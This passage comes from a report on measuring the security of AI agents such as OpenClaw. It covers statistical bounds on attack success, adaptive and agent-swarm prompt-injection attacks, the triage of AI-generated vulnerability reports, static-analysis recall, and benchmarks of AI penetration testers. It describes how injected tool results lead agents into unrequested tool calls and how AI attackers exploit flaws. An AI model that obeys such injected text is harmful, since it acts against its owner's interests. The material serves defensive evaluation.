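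The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the formula is approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. After thirty failures, the attack could still work up to about 10% of the time. The last column of the table shows what such a rate would mean for an owner whose attacker can make 100 attempts.

| Failures, with no success | Upper bound by 3/n | Exact upper bound | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts, if the rate is at the exact bound |
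|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 26% |

The confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of failures this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero.

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists the rule's assumptions as independent trials, two possible outcomes and a constant probability of success. For an agent, this means repeating one attack in fresh sessions with the same model and settings. Thirty rewordings of one idea may provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials if the model has learned to refuse the idea itself. A model provider can also change the probability by updating the model during the test.

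The bound also depends on the tester noticing successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which discusses the same rule in medicine, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm if they report finding none. In a security test, an agent might carry out a hostile command without mentioning it, and a tester who reads only the replies would record the attack as a failure.

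### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from each failure breaks the assumptions that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that change the prompt to keep a model on its user's task. One marks off trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but a search that revised its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

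The gap isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with the adaptive attacks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

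A later experiment shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's ability. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an agent receives a tool result containing an attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent then makes a particular tool call unrelated to its user's request. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attempts, and can make up to 320 attempts in each scenario.

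Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. Three weaker Gemini models each attacked it and failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. By the rule of three, each would succeed in fewer than about 3% of similar scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the three weaker models, succeeded in 8% when it could read the target's reasoning. The 3% bound therefore applies only to the weaker attackers, within 150 attempts and without access to the target's reasoning.

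The experiment also shows that trials are not independent when the attacker can reuse strategies that worked in earlier ones. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 66% of the scenarios with a fixed collection of strategies, and in 95% when it started with none but could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and the tool calls they tried to trigger were mostly harmless. The percentages therefore don't predict how often attacks on Google's products would succeed. They can still be used to compare attackers, because every attacker faced the same target in the same scenarios.

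Testers also have to develop new attacks for each new system. CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks developed specifically for the new version succeeded far more often than the known ones.

Many failed attacks by an adaptive attacker are stronger evidence that a defence works than many failed attacks from a fixed list, but they are harder to turn into a bound on the attack success rate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

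The rule of three would put the filter's failure rate below 0.02%, but the attacks were not independent, and a better attacker might find a form of the secret that the filter doesn't recognize. Unlike a model's tendency to refuse, the filter's rules can be read, so a reviewer can work out which forms would get through. That would give an owner a firmer basis for trusting the filter than the 15,000 failed attacks alone.

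## How many of the reported flaws are real?

OpenClaw's maintainers received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. They published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, released these figures along with separate counts for reports rated Critical. Subtracting the Critical counts from the totals gives the second row of the table.

| Rating | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
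|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| Lower or unrated | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) | 28 (2%) |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) | 28 (2%) |

About 42% of the reports that the maintainers had decided on led to an advisory. These reports came from people, from AI tools and from people using AI tools, so the figure is not the precision of any one tool. For example, the totals would be the same if careful testers had sent 400 reports, 90% of them valid, and everyone else had sent 881, 20% of them valid.

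The maintainers who judge the reports also have an interest in the result. Rejecting a report spares them a fix and keeps an advisory off the project's record. But if the flaw is real, the report's author may publish it anyway, or an attacker may exploit it. Steinberger doesn't say whether the 746 reports include duplicates, or reports that led to a small fix without an advisory.

The low acceptance rate for Critical reports may be partly due to rating changes. If the maintainers lower a genuine report's rating from Critical to High before publishing it, it moves to the second row of the table. A rejected report probably keeps the rating its author chose.

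### Findings that OpenClaw accepted

In mid-February, Fort counted the credits on the 73 advisories published by then and found AISLE's staff on 15, more than any other group. One of the 15 was Critical, nine were High and five were Moderate. The Critical flaw let an anonymous phone caller get past the list of permitted numbers and reach the agent's tools.

These figures show that AISLE found real flaws, but not what share of its reports were correct. Its precision would be 75% if it sent 20 reports, but only 15% if it sent 100. Fort mentions further reports that OpenClaw was still working on, but doesn't say how many OpenClaw had rejected.

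The record for Endor Labs is more complete. The company reported seven flaws, and Infosecurity Magazine lists six that OpenClaw had patched by 18 February, four rated High and two Moderate. The seventh, the `apply_patch` flaw, also led to an advisory. All seven were therefore real by OpenClaw's standard, but people had confirmed the engine's findings, so this result doesn't show how accurate its unfiltered output was.

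A scanner from depthfirst, another security company, found one of the most serious early flaws. According to *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, OpenClaw's web console accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it immediately and sent it the owner's access token. Each step looked safe on its own, but the scanner flagged the combination. OpenClaw rated the flaw High and now asks the owner to confirm a new address.

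### The scan with 512 findings

In January 2026, the maintainers of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, received an automated scan report as issue 1796 on GitHub. The report listed 512 findings, eight of them Critical. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* (2026) repeated the numbers in February, attributing them to an unnamed "security audit" and linking to a post in a Facebook group. By March, according to Claw Times, the website Comparitech was calling the scan a Kaspersky audit.

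centminmod's *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)*, a guide based partly on summaries by AI models, identifies the scanner as version 1.0.15 of the Argus Security Platform. Argus combined four conventional scanners with an analysis by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Almost half of the findings (255) came from Gitleaks, which searches for text that looks like a password or key. Most of its matches were test data and random identifiers. Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, produced 190, including unencrypted connections that never left the machine and text in the project's change log. Another 20 were known flaws in third-party packages, which need routine updates, and eight were unconfirmed secrets. The guide doesn't break down the other 39.

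It does give a verdict on each of the eight Critical claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw stores login tokens unencrypted | True, but intended | Only the owner's account can read the file |
| A login lacks protection against forged responses | False | The code checks the value that comes back |
| The code contains a client secret | True, but standard practice | An installed program can't keep such a secret |
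| Two token renewals can collide | False | The code holds a lock during renewal |
| File permission checks are inadequate | True, but intended | OpenClaw sets the permissions at every write |
| Agent folders allow path traversal | False | A helper resolves the path, and the names come from settings |
| Callers can bypass webhook signatures | True, but restricted | Only a developer option turns the check off |
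| Token expiry checks are inadequate | False | The code checks expiry at every use |

According to the guide, none of the eight reported flaws was an actual vulnerability. Steinberger had replied similarly on the issue, calling some items accurate but "by design" and others incorrect or overstated. The maintainers then closed the issue.

### Errors in the review

The guide compares what five AI models wrote about the scan and settles their disagreements by citing the source code. Kimi K2.5 had accepted all eight Critical claims, and Gemini 3.0 Pro had accepted the claim about colliding token renewals. The guide doesn't make clear whether a person or a model did the final check, but readers can verify the verdicts themselves using the files and line numbers it cites.

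The path traversal verdict relies partly on a helper that converts a path to its full form, but this conversion doesn't keep the path inside a permitted folder, as the `apply_patch` flaw showed. The verdict therefore depends on the other reason, that the names come from settings an outsider can't change.

The other weak verdict concerns the login to Google's Gemini service. During this login, Google sends the user's browser back to OpenClaw with a temporary code. Two random values protect the login. OpenClaw sends the "state" through the browser and gets it back, so it can recognize a response to a login it started. It should keep the "verifier" secret until it exchanges the code for an access token, so that someone who steals only the code can't use it.

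OpenClaw used the same value for the OAuth state and the verifier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34511* (2026) explains that an attacker who captured the return address would therefore get both the authorization code and the verifier. The vulnerability database OSV (2026) lists the April advisory for this flaw, and GitLab's *GHSA-6g25-pc82-vfwp* (2026) describes the same mistake in the Mac app's login to Anthropic.

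The guide had cited the comparison between the returned state and the verifier as proof that the login was safe. Argus was wrong that this check was missing, but the code that performed it apparently contained a different flaw, so a verdict of "false" applies only to the claim as written.

The scan also seems to have missed the flaw that depthfirst found. That flaw affected every release up to 2026.1.28, so the scanned code almost certainly contained it, but none of the eight Critical claims describes it.

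### Why false reports look convincing

Many false reports describe a piece of code accurately but don't account for a safeguard elsewhere. The claim about colliding token renewals is an example. People who read code by hand can make the same mistake. In January 2026, Saad Khalid claimed in a Medium article that Clawdbot had eight critical flaws, based on what he called a complete white-box penetration test. centminmod judged none of them exploitable as described.

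Khalid claimed that a caller could make the log reader open any file. But a log request has no field for a file name, and OpenClaw takes the file's location from its settings. Khalid also claimed that an agent could approve its own commands, but the gateway checks the caller's role and blocks agents from approving anything.

Some of these claims were still close to real flaws. Khalid wrote that an attacker could run commands through the sandbox's setup instruction. The guide calls this overstated because the commands run inside the container. But OpenClaw had a High-rated command injection flaw in the same part of the code, and another researcher received credit for it. Khalid also warned about dangerous environment variables, which OpenClaw later began to block. *Second security audit (Medium article)*, a later version of the guide's review, links that claim to a GitHub advisory. A count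 of only the claims that are exploitable "as described" excludes both.

Other reports treat an agent's intended capabilities as flaws. Steinberger's examples include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution) and "plugins execute code". OpenClaw's security documentation lists similar misreadings, such as treating the owner's local shell shortcut as a remote attack. A route from a user's message to a shell may be the main feature of a personal agent, though it would be alarming in most web applications.

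The severity of a real flaw can also be exaggerated. Replying to kykeonaut's post *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, Steinberger accepted that the flaw was real but denied that just any message on Telegram or Discord could take over every installation. He wrote that the attacker already needed access to the gateway and permission to send commands. An earlier fix had added a permission check to one route for approving devices, but a chat command used the same approval function without passing it the caller's permissions.

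Severity is partly a matter of judgement, even for accepted flaws. GitHub rated the Gemini login flaw High, but INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gave it scores of 5.3 and 6.0, both Medium.

### What a written trust model changes

The January version of Clawdbot's *Security Policy* (2026) gave an email address and asked for steps to reproduce the flaw, its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. It didn't say what counted as a flaw. After the project became OpenClaw, the policy excluded public exposure to the internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection.

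Current policies require much more. OpenClaw asks for the exact lines at fault, the tested version, a demonstration that works on current code, and an impact on one of its documented trust boundaries. Reporters must also explain why none of the exclusions applies. These requirements cover most of the five claims a finding can combine, but not how many installations are exposed.

Suppose a researcher shows that a hostile web page can make the agent run a command that the owner's settings allow. The three policies would treat the report differently:

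| Policy | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The policy gives no reason to reject it |
| First list of exclusions | Reject it, because it is a prompt injection |
| Detailed trust model | Reject it, unless the command also gets past a control such as the sandbox |

Read literally, the first list would also have excluded reports of prompt injections that broke out of the sandbox. The detailed policy allows such reports, so it is more precise as well as stricter.

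Steinberger describes the policy as a "triage tool" that maintainers can cite when they close a report. Researchers and their tools can also use it to discard weak findings before sending them. But the rules changed while the reports were arriving, which makes the 746 rejections harder to interpret. The detailed policy also lets maintainers close a report as invalid if it lacks required information, so some rejected reports may describe real flaws.

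### The dispute over defaults

Many researchers object more to the assumptions behind the rejections than to individual rejections. CertiK, a security company, argues that OpenClaw outgrew a design meant for trusted local environments. Intruder, another security company, says that people without technical knowledge could connect sensitive services to OpenClaw without facing any security checks. On this view, misconfiguration by the owner is a poor reason to dismiss a flaw when the software makes misconfiguration easy.

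The early exposure of gateways supports the reports of flaws. Kaspersky reports that one researcher found nearly a thousand installations open to the internet without authentication. Another, Jamieson O'Reilly, obtained service keys and months of chat history, and could run commands as an administrator. By default, OpenClaw trusted connections from the machine it ran on. A badly configured proxy in front of it could make outside requests look local, so OpenClaw trusted those too.

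A policy that excludes public exposure would reject a report about a publicly exposed installation, though the owner would still be at risk. OpenClaw evidently took O'Reilly's research seriously, because he later became responsible for its security and trust. OpenClaw's built-in audit command also warns about several dangerous settings, including missing authentication on a gateway that other machines can reach.

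The project's attitude to vulnerabilities seems to have changed as it grew. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* quotes an early reply that put off looking at them until the software was "production ready or commercial". By April, Steinberger had written that companies used the software in production and that most of the hardening protected against threats its ordinary users would never face.

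The *Agents of Chaos* study raises the same question about defaults. Steinberger objects that its researchers switched off OpenClaw's safeguards and then presented the failures as what ordinary users would experience. He notes that the paper later acknowledged the disabled guardrails, but the headlines didn't change. He also points to the rule of one trusted person per agent.

Disabling guardrails and letting strangers share an agent both depart from the recommended setup, which supports Steinberger's objection. But by default, an ordinary installation also runs without the sandbox and lets the agent use the shell without asking. He therefore can't dismiss all the failures as products of an artificial test, although they don't show how often a properly separated, single-owner agent would fail.

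The disagreement continued after the project matured. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an August article in The Register, says that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and that the new store for secrets was unencrypted. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers explain that users complained about tighter limits on the agent's workspace, while looser limits risked security incidents.

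### The cost of sorting reports

OpenClaw received about 12 security reports a day between January and April. Steinberger writes that each security advisory used to mean stopping other work to reproduce, fix and publish the flaw, which was annoying with five advisories a year but unworkable with 15 a day.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. He said a report might take two to eight hours. At that rate, OpenClaw's 746 invalid reports would have taken roughly 1,500 to 6,000 hours, or the full-time work of two to nine people over the same period. The true figure is probably towards the lower end or below it, because maintainers can reject some reports at a glance.

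Such reports cost very little to produce. devatsecure's *Argus Security*, which appears to describe a later version of the tool behind the 512 findings, says a full scan costs about 35 cents and takes three to five minutes. It describes the problem as "500+ raw findings, mostly noise" and claims the tool removes 60–70% of false positives. The option to prove a finding with a working exploit is off by default.

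Robinson says many people who send reports can't answer questions about them because an AI tool found the supposed flaw and sometimes submitted it too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports the project received in 2025 were legitimate. He closed its bounty programme in January 2026. After a month's break, the project began accepting reports through the platform HackerOne again, but without paying for them.

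Ending bounties may discourage some automated reports, but OpenClaw received its 1,309 reports without offering one. Steinberger attributes the reports partly to reputation, since researchers can present each CVE as a professional achievement. He wants people who report and fix a flaw to get more credit than those who only report it.

Other submissions add to maintainers' work. Some contributors opened hundreds of pull requests at once, and others copied existing ones to build a record of accepted contributions. MyClaw reports that Pi, the framework OpenClaw is built on, tightened its contribution rules after receiving 30 to 50 AI-generated issues a day.

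False alarms from the project's own tools also take time to resolve. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, the skill registry. About 460 were appeals from skill authors whose work an automated check had wrongly flagged.

The maintainers have responded with more automation and more staff. OpenClaw now runs several code analysers before accepting changes and uses a tool called ClawSweeper to sort issues and proposed changes. Tencent has contributed full-time maintainers. Steinberger also asks contributors for screenshots and transcripts of their conversations with AI agents, as evidence that they tested the change and thought it through.

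### Have AI reports become more accurate?

AI models have become better at finding flaws, but this doesn't necessarily improve the average report. A careful team can use a stronger model to find more real flaws, while someone else submits the model's first answer without checking it. Steinberger says the number of reports fell significantly over the months before 30 April as the project hardened its code. Stricter rules or fewer careless reporters could also explain the fall, and he gives no monthly acceptance rates.

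The best late-2026 figure comes from an audit of OpenClaw by the security company Trail of Bits. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the company combined research assisted by OpenAI's Codex with human review and confirmed 24 flaws across 27 private advisories. Two were rated High severity, 16 Medium and six Low, and none was Critical.

The ratio of 24 to 27, or 89%, isn't a reliable measure of precision, because one advisory may cover several flaws and several advisories may concern the same flaw. It also doesn't show how many false findings experts had already discarded when they reviewed the AI-assisted work. To learn whether AI reports are improving, a project would need to publish monthly acceptance rates, separated by how the reporters found and checked each flaw.

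## How much do automated assessments miss?

Reviewers can identify false alarms by checking the findings in a tool's report, but missed flaws don't appear there. Measuring misses therefore requires a list of real flaws from another source. Even then, the result does not apply to parts of the software that the tool never examined.

### What an assessment covers

Coverage has four dimensions. ClawAudit, a set of rules for agent frameworks by Zhang and colleagues, shows how each can leave a gap.

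| Dimension | What a report should state | Limit of ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which programs and files the tool examined | It reads only JavaScript and TypeScript |
| Configuration | Which settings the test used or assumed | It doesn't run the program, so it tests no installation's settings |
| Version | Which release or revision the tool examined | Its scan of the whole repository used the code of 5 June 2026 |
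| Class of flaw | Which types of mistake the tool can recognize | It has no rules for faulty audit logs or for overloads that show only at run time |

A test can also miss combinations of these dimensions. If a tester attacks the gateway with the sandbox on and the browser tool with the sandbox off, the test covers both components and both settings, but not the browser tool with the sandbox on.

The number of findings doesn't show how much an assessment missed. Zhang and colleagues got 216 findings when they ran CodeQL's standard security queries on OpenClaw's 16,433 source files. But 21 of the 104 queries, including the main ones for command injection and SSRF, hadn't finished after four hours each.

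A high success rate among a tool's own candidates can mislead in the same way. In tests of five coding agents, Lv and colleagues derived an average of 14 possible attack paths per agent and confirmed 8.8 flaws, in about 40 minutes. That 63% success rate is good, but it doesn't measure how many attack paths they missed.

### Fixed rules and 446 known flaws

Zhang and colleagues built OpenClawBench from OpenClaw's own advisories to measure what their rules miss. They collected all 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, then dropped 130 because they couldn't find the code change that fixed the flaw and 26 because the fix touched no JavaScript or TypeScript. For each of the remaining 446, they saved the files that the fix changed, as they were just before it.

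They then split the set by date. The 229 advisories from before 1 April were available while they wrote the rules. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules, and tested the rules on them once. A random split would have been an easier test, since near-identical flaws that OpenClaw fixed in the same week could have appeared in both groups.

The comparison used two analysers, Semgrep Pro with about 2,815 general rules and CodeQL with its 104 standard queries. It then added 47 ClawAudit rules to Semgrep Pro and 30 ClawAudit queries to CodeQL.

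| Tool | Recall on the earlier 229 | Recall on the held-out 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 25.3% (58) | 21.7% (47) |
| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit | 65.5% (150) | 66.8% (145) |
| CodeQL | 12.2% (28) | 13.8% (30) |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% (181) | 75.1% (163) |

General rules do badly because they were written for conventional web applications. ClawAudit's rules detect operations that agents perform, and many of them check for missing safeguards. For example, one CodeQL query flags code that builds a file path from a value with a name like "filename" or "input" if the surrounding function never checks that the path stays inside a permitted folder.

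Recall was nearly the same for the earlier and later advisories, so the rules did more than match the examples they were based on. But both groups come from one project, whose developers reuse names and habits. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents but haven't yet tested this.

The averages also hide large differences between classes of flaw. The next table covers all 446 advisories, including those that the rules came from.

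| Class of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep Pro | With ClawAudit | CodeQL | With ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link out of a permitted folder | 15 | 0% | 87% | 20% | 87% |
| Path traversal | 31 | 16% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Command injection | 30 | 43% | 73% | 20% | 80% |
| Authorization bypass | 77 | 23% | 58% | 9% | 81% |
| Incomplete list of forbidden values | 16 | 13% | 38% | 13% | 50% |

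The last class is hard for any fixed rule to detect, because recognizing that a list omits a dangerous entry requires knowing what belongs on it. Authorization also depends on intent, but the check is often in a helper function with a recognizable name. CodeQL can detect a call to such a helper anywhere in the surrounding function, which probably explains its lead over Semgrep on authorization.

Even when average recall for a vulnerability class is good, recall on later cases can be lower. With ClawAudit, CodeQL found 90% of the command injections among the earlier advisories but 60% of the ten later ones. The second figure was lower because two of the queries described the unsafe code too narrowly.

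### Why these recall figures are too generous

Zhang and colleagues count a flaw as detected if the tool reports anything in a file that the fix changed, even if the report concerns a different line or type of mistake. A warning about an unlimited file size would count as detecting a missing login check if both were in the same file.

The saved snapshots contain only the changed files. The 75.1% is therefore the share of snapshots in which CodeQL with ClawAudit reported something in production code. Some of those reports will have been right by accident. For example, if a fix touched three files and a tool had a 20% chance of raising an unrelated alarm in each, the tool would "detect" 49% of such flaws (1 − 0.8³) without recognizing any of them.

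Unrelated alarms seem to be common. On the whole repository, Semgrep with ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings in production code and CodeQL with ClawAudit produced 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each and judged that three from each matched the pattern the rule described, a precision of 12% (6 out of 50). This measure is lenient because nobody showed that an attacker could exploit the six.

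All six came from narrow rules. The rules that fire most often had no correct findings in the sample. This suggests that a team could switch off several of them and lose little, and that some of these rules' recall comes from accidental hits.

The same generous counting applies to the ordinary analysers, so part of ClawAudit's advantage is surely real. For links that lead out of a folder, detections rose from 0 of 15 to 13 of 15, which is hard to explain by accident. But rules that raise thousands of alarms add accidental hits as well as true ones, so the improvement is probably inflated too.

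Running each rule on the fixed version of a file would help show whether it detects the flaw. If the rule still fires, it probably wasn't detecting the flaw. OpenClawBench has no repaired or harmless files for this test. This control matters because the agents in the earlier experiment with Python samples flagged vulnerable and fixed code at nearly the same rate.

Two features of the benchmark, however, can lower a tool's score. A tool gets no credit for reporting the true origin of a flaw if the developers repaired it in a different file. CodeQL also had only the few files in each snapshot to analyze, so it couldn't follow data through the rest of the program. Its 13.8% may therefore understate what the standard queries could find in the complete code, at least when they finish running.

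### Language-model auditors on known flaws

A fair comparison with a language-model auditor would require testing it on the same 217 flaws and counting detections by the same rule. The closest published results are based on smaller sets of flaws and stricter counting rules.

Lv and colleagues tested their auditor, AgentLens, on 20 known OpenClaw flaws. It found 15 (75%), while Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found no more than two. With only 20 flaws tested, AgentLens's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

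AgentLens's recall could be much lower on unpublished flaws than on the published ones used to test it. AgentLens searches public vulnerability databases, including GitHub's, for the names of the components it is auditing. This is sensible in real use, because a flaw in one agent often recurs in another, but in a test on published flaws the search could return the advisory describing the flaw AgentLens is supposed to find.

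*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 72 published flaws from 12 agent projects, including ten flaws from OpenClaw. Each comes with a working copy of the vulnerable version and a fixed check for whether an attack succeeded. The auditor receives the source code but no advisory number, description or hint about where to look.

The system divides the job between two agents. The first searches the code, keeps a queue of leads, and records each possible route from an attacker's input to a sensitive operation. The second uses those routes to attack the running copy through only the interface a real attacker would have. It revises each failed attempt and plays no part in deciding whether an attack counts as a success.

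Averaged over three runs, the system found and exploited 59.3% of the flaws, compared with 38.4% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on the same model. However, the specialized system used far more computing. When Liang and colleagues gave Codex an equal token budget, it reached 46.3%, so more than a third of the original gap came from the extra computing rather than the system's design.

One project, the academic assistant GPT_Academic, also supplied 22 of the 72 flaws. Without them, the system succeeded on 24 of 50 (48%) in its first run, and Codex on 14. The 48% figure is probably a better guide than 59.3% to how such an auditor would do on an unfamiliar framework.

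These figures aren't directly comparable with ClawAudit's 75.1%. An auditor that located a flaw exactly but failed to exploit it would score nothing in Liang and colleagues' test, whereas a vague warning in the right file was enough in ClawAudit's. The two tests also used different flaws. Liang and colleagues kept only those with a concrete harmful outcome that a program could verify, which may exclude subtle permission errors. All 72 of their flaws were public, so the model may have seen some in training even though the task withheld the details.

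The sets of known flaws are even smaller for MCP servers. In the set of 24 that He and colleagues compiled, one more detection would raise a tool's recall by about four percentage points.

A measured recall can also depend on luck. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) kept the target, instructions and surrounding program constant and ran each of four models 100 times. The number of fully successful runs ranged from 25 for one model to 85 for another. None of the four was a leading model by late 2026, but the results still show why recall should be measured over repeated runs. If an agent finds a flaw in half its runs, the flaw will appear found or missed depending on which run somebody publishes.

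### How well AI penetration testers do on benchmarks

By late 2026, the best AI systems could find and prove flaws in real software without help, and most of what they reported was correct. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the evidence up to 7 November. They graded systems by how much of the work a person still has to do and by how often the results hold up. They concluded that agents had found and confirmed flaws unaided at expert accuracy, whether they used restricted models, public products or models that anyone can download. Where no expert rate has been published, they set expert accuracy at about nine correct results in ten.

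Some of the figures behind that judgement are impressive:

| System | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model | Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings they assessed | Precision |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial testing agent | A security firm confirmed 96% of its findings | Precision |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model | 94.5% of its reports on one production program were true | Precision |
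| GLM 5.3, a downloadable model | It built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview | Success on known flaws |

The first three don't show how many flaws were missed. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because people can check every result a system delivers, but the flaws it misses in real software are unknown.

The DeepSeek result, which appears to come from Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, shows how much that choice can conceal. In that experiment, one version of the model discarded more than a fifth of its correct findings while reviewing its own work.

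Tests on prepared targets can measure misses because the testers know which vulnerabilities are there. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one vulnerable program alongside one or three others with no known flaws. The agent received only the server's address and some standard tools, and had to obtain a shell within a limit such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

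The 19 models had success rates from 10.7% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, followed closely by Claude Opus 4.5. Adding more harmless programs to the server made little difference. Models with higher general ability did better, and all 19 date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher.

The count of 300 servers is somewhat misleading because they contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers, and a model that can't exploit a flaw on one server will often fail on the other nine. Luo and colleagues also gave each model three tries per server and counted the server as exploited if any try succeeded. The 69.3% success rate over three tries therefore corresponds to a single-try rate somewhere between about 33%, if every server were equally hard and the tries were independent, and 69.3%, if each server were either always or never exploited.

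The task is also narrow. The agents had Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits, and often needed to identify the vulnerable program and choose the right exploit for it. Developers disclosed one of the 30 flaws, in Langflow, in April 2025, three months after Gemini 3 Pro Preview's training data ends. The model still exploited it because Metasploit already had a module for it. This is useful, but it is closer to matching software versions to known flaws and confirming that an exploit works than to discovering a flaw.

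Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and found that the ways researchers assess security agents are often incomparable. The differences matter even more when someone tries to carry a benchmark score over to an agent framework:

| | Luo and colleagues' servers | The 104 XBOW web applications | A framework such as OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
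| Flaws in the target | One known flaw | One planted flaw | Hundreds published, and an unknown number left |
| When the tester may stop | After getting a shell | After finding a hidden string | Never with certainty |
| What counts as success | Control of the machine | Possession of the string | Crossing a boundary in the project's trust model |
| Is a language model part of the target? | No | Usually not | Yes |

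The second row matters most because maintainers need to know about every way into a program, and a benchmark that ends at the first success doesn't measure that. It measures something attackers care about, since they need only one way in. MAPTA solved 80 of 104 challenges (77%), but this doesn't imply that it would find 77% of the flaws in a program that has 50, because each challenge ended at the first success.

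Most OpenClaw flaws would also be a poor fit for a test that requires the agent to obtain a shell. Authorization bypass is the largest class in OpenClawBench, with 77 of the 446 advisories. Many of these flaws let a caller do something that would be normal for another user, so an agent looking for a dramatic effect could miss them.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

All of these recall figures depend on a list of known flaws. Without such a list, assessors can roughly estimate recall with a method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

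A method called capture-recapture can estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two security tools' findings. If the tools find n₁ and n₂ real flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The method is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the true total in advance.

OpenClawBench can be used to check the method because the number of known flaws is on record. On the 217 held-out advisories, Semgrep Pro detected 47 and CodeQL 30. Together they detected 68, so 9 were found by both. Semgrep therefore found 30% of CodeQL's 30. If it found the same share of all the advisories, the total would be about 157, compared with the actual 217. The earlier advisories allow the same calculation.

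| Advisories | Semgrep Pro | CodeQL | Found by both | Estimated total | Known total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 April | 58 | 28 | 12 | 135 | 229 |
| From 1 April | 47 | 30 | 9 | 157 | 217 |

Both estimates are far too low. The true totals are higher than the known ones because the table includes only discovered flaws.

The method assumes that a flaw found by one tool is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If that were true, the tools would share an average of 6.5 detections for the later advisories and 7.1 for the earlier ones. They actually shared 9 and 12. The excess for the later advisories could be chance, but a combined overlap this large would occur by chance only about 1–2% of the time, so the tools evidently tend to find the same flaws.

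An example shows why this lowers the estimate. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. Each of two tools finds half the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones, so each finds 55. Both tools find about 25 of the same flaws, almost all of them easy. The formula gives 55 × 55 / 25, or roughly 120 flaws instead of 200. The estimate is therefore closer to the number of easy flaws than to the total. Flaws that neither tool can recognize don't affect the calculation.

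In OpenClawBench, a fix that changed many files also gave both tools more places to raise an alarm. This made them more likely to get credit, whether or not they had recognized the flaw.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one tool looks only for command injection and another only for missing logins, they will have almost no findings in common, and the estimate will be enormous. If they have none in common, the formula gives no estimate. Small changes in the overlap also affect the result. Had Semgrep and CodeQL shared six of the later flaws instead of nine, the estimate would have been 235. Mistakes about whether two reports describe the same flaw can therefore change the estimate substantially, and the double numbering of advisories makes such mistakes easy.

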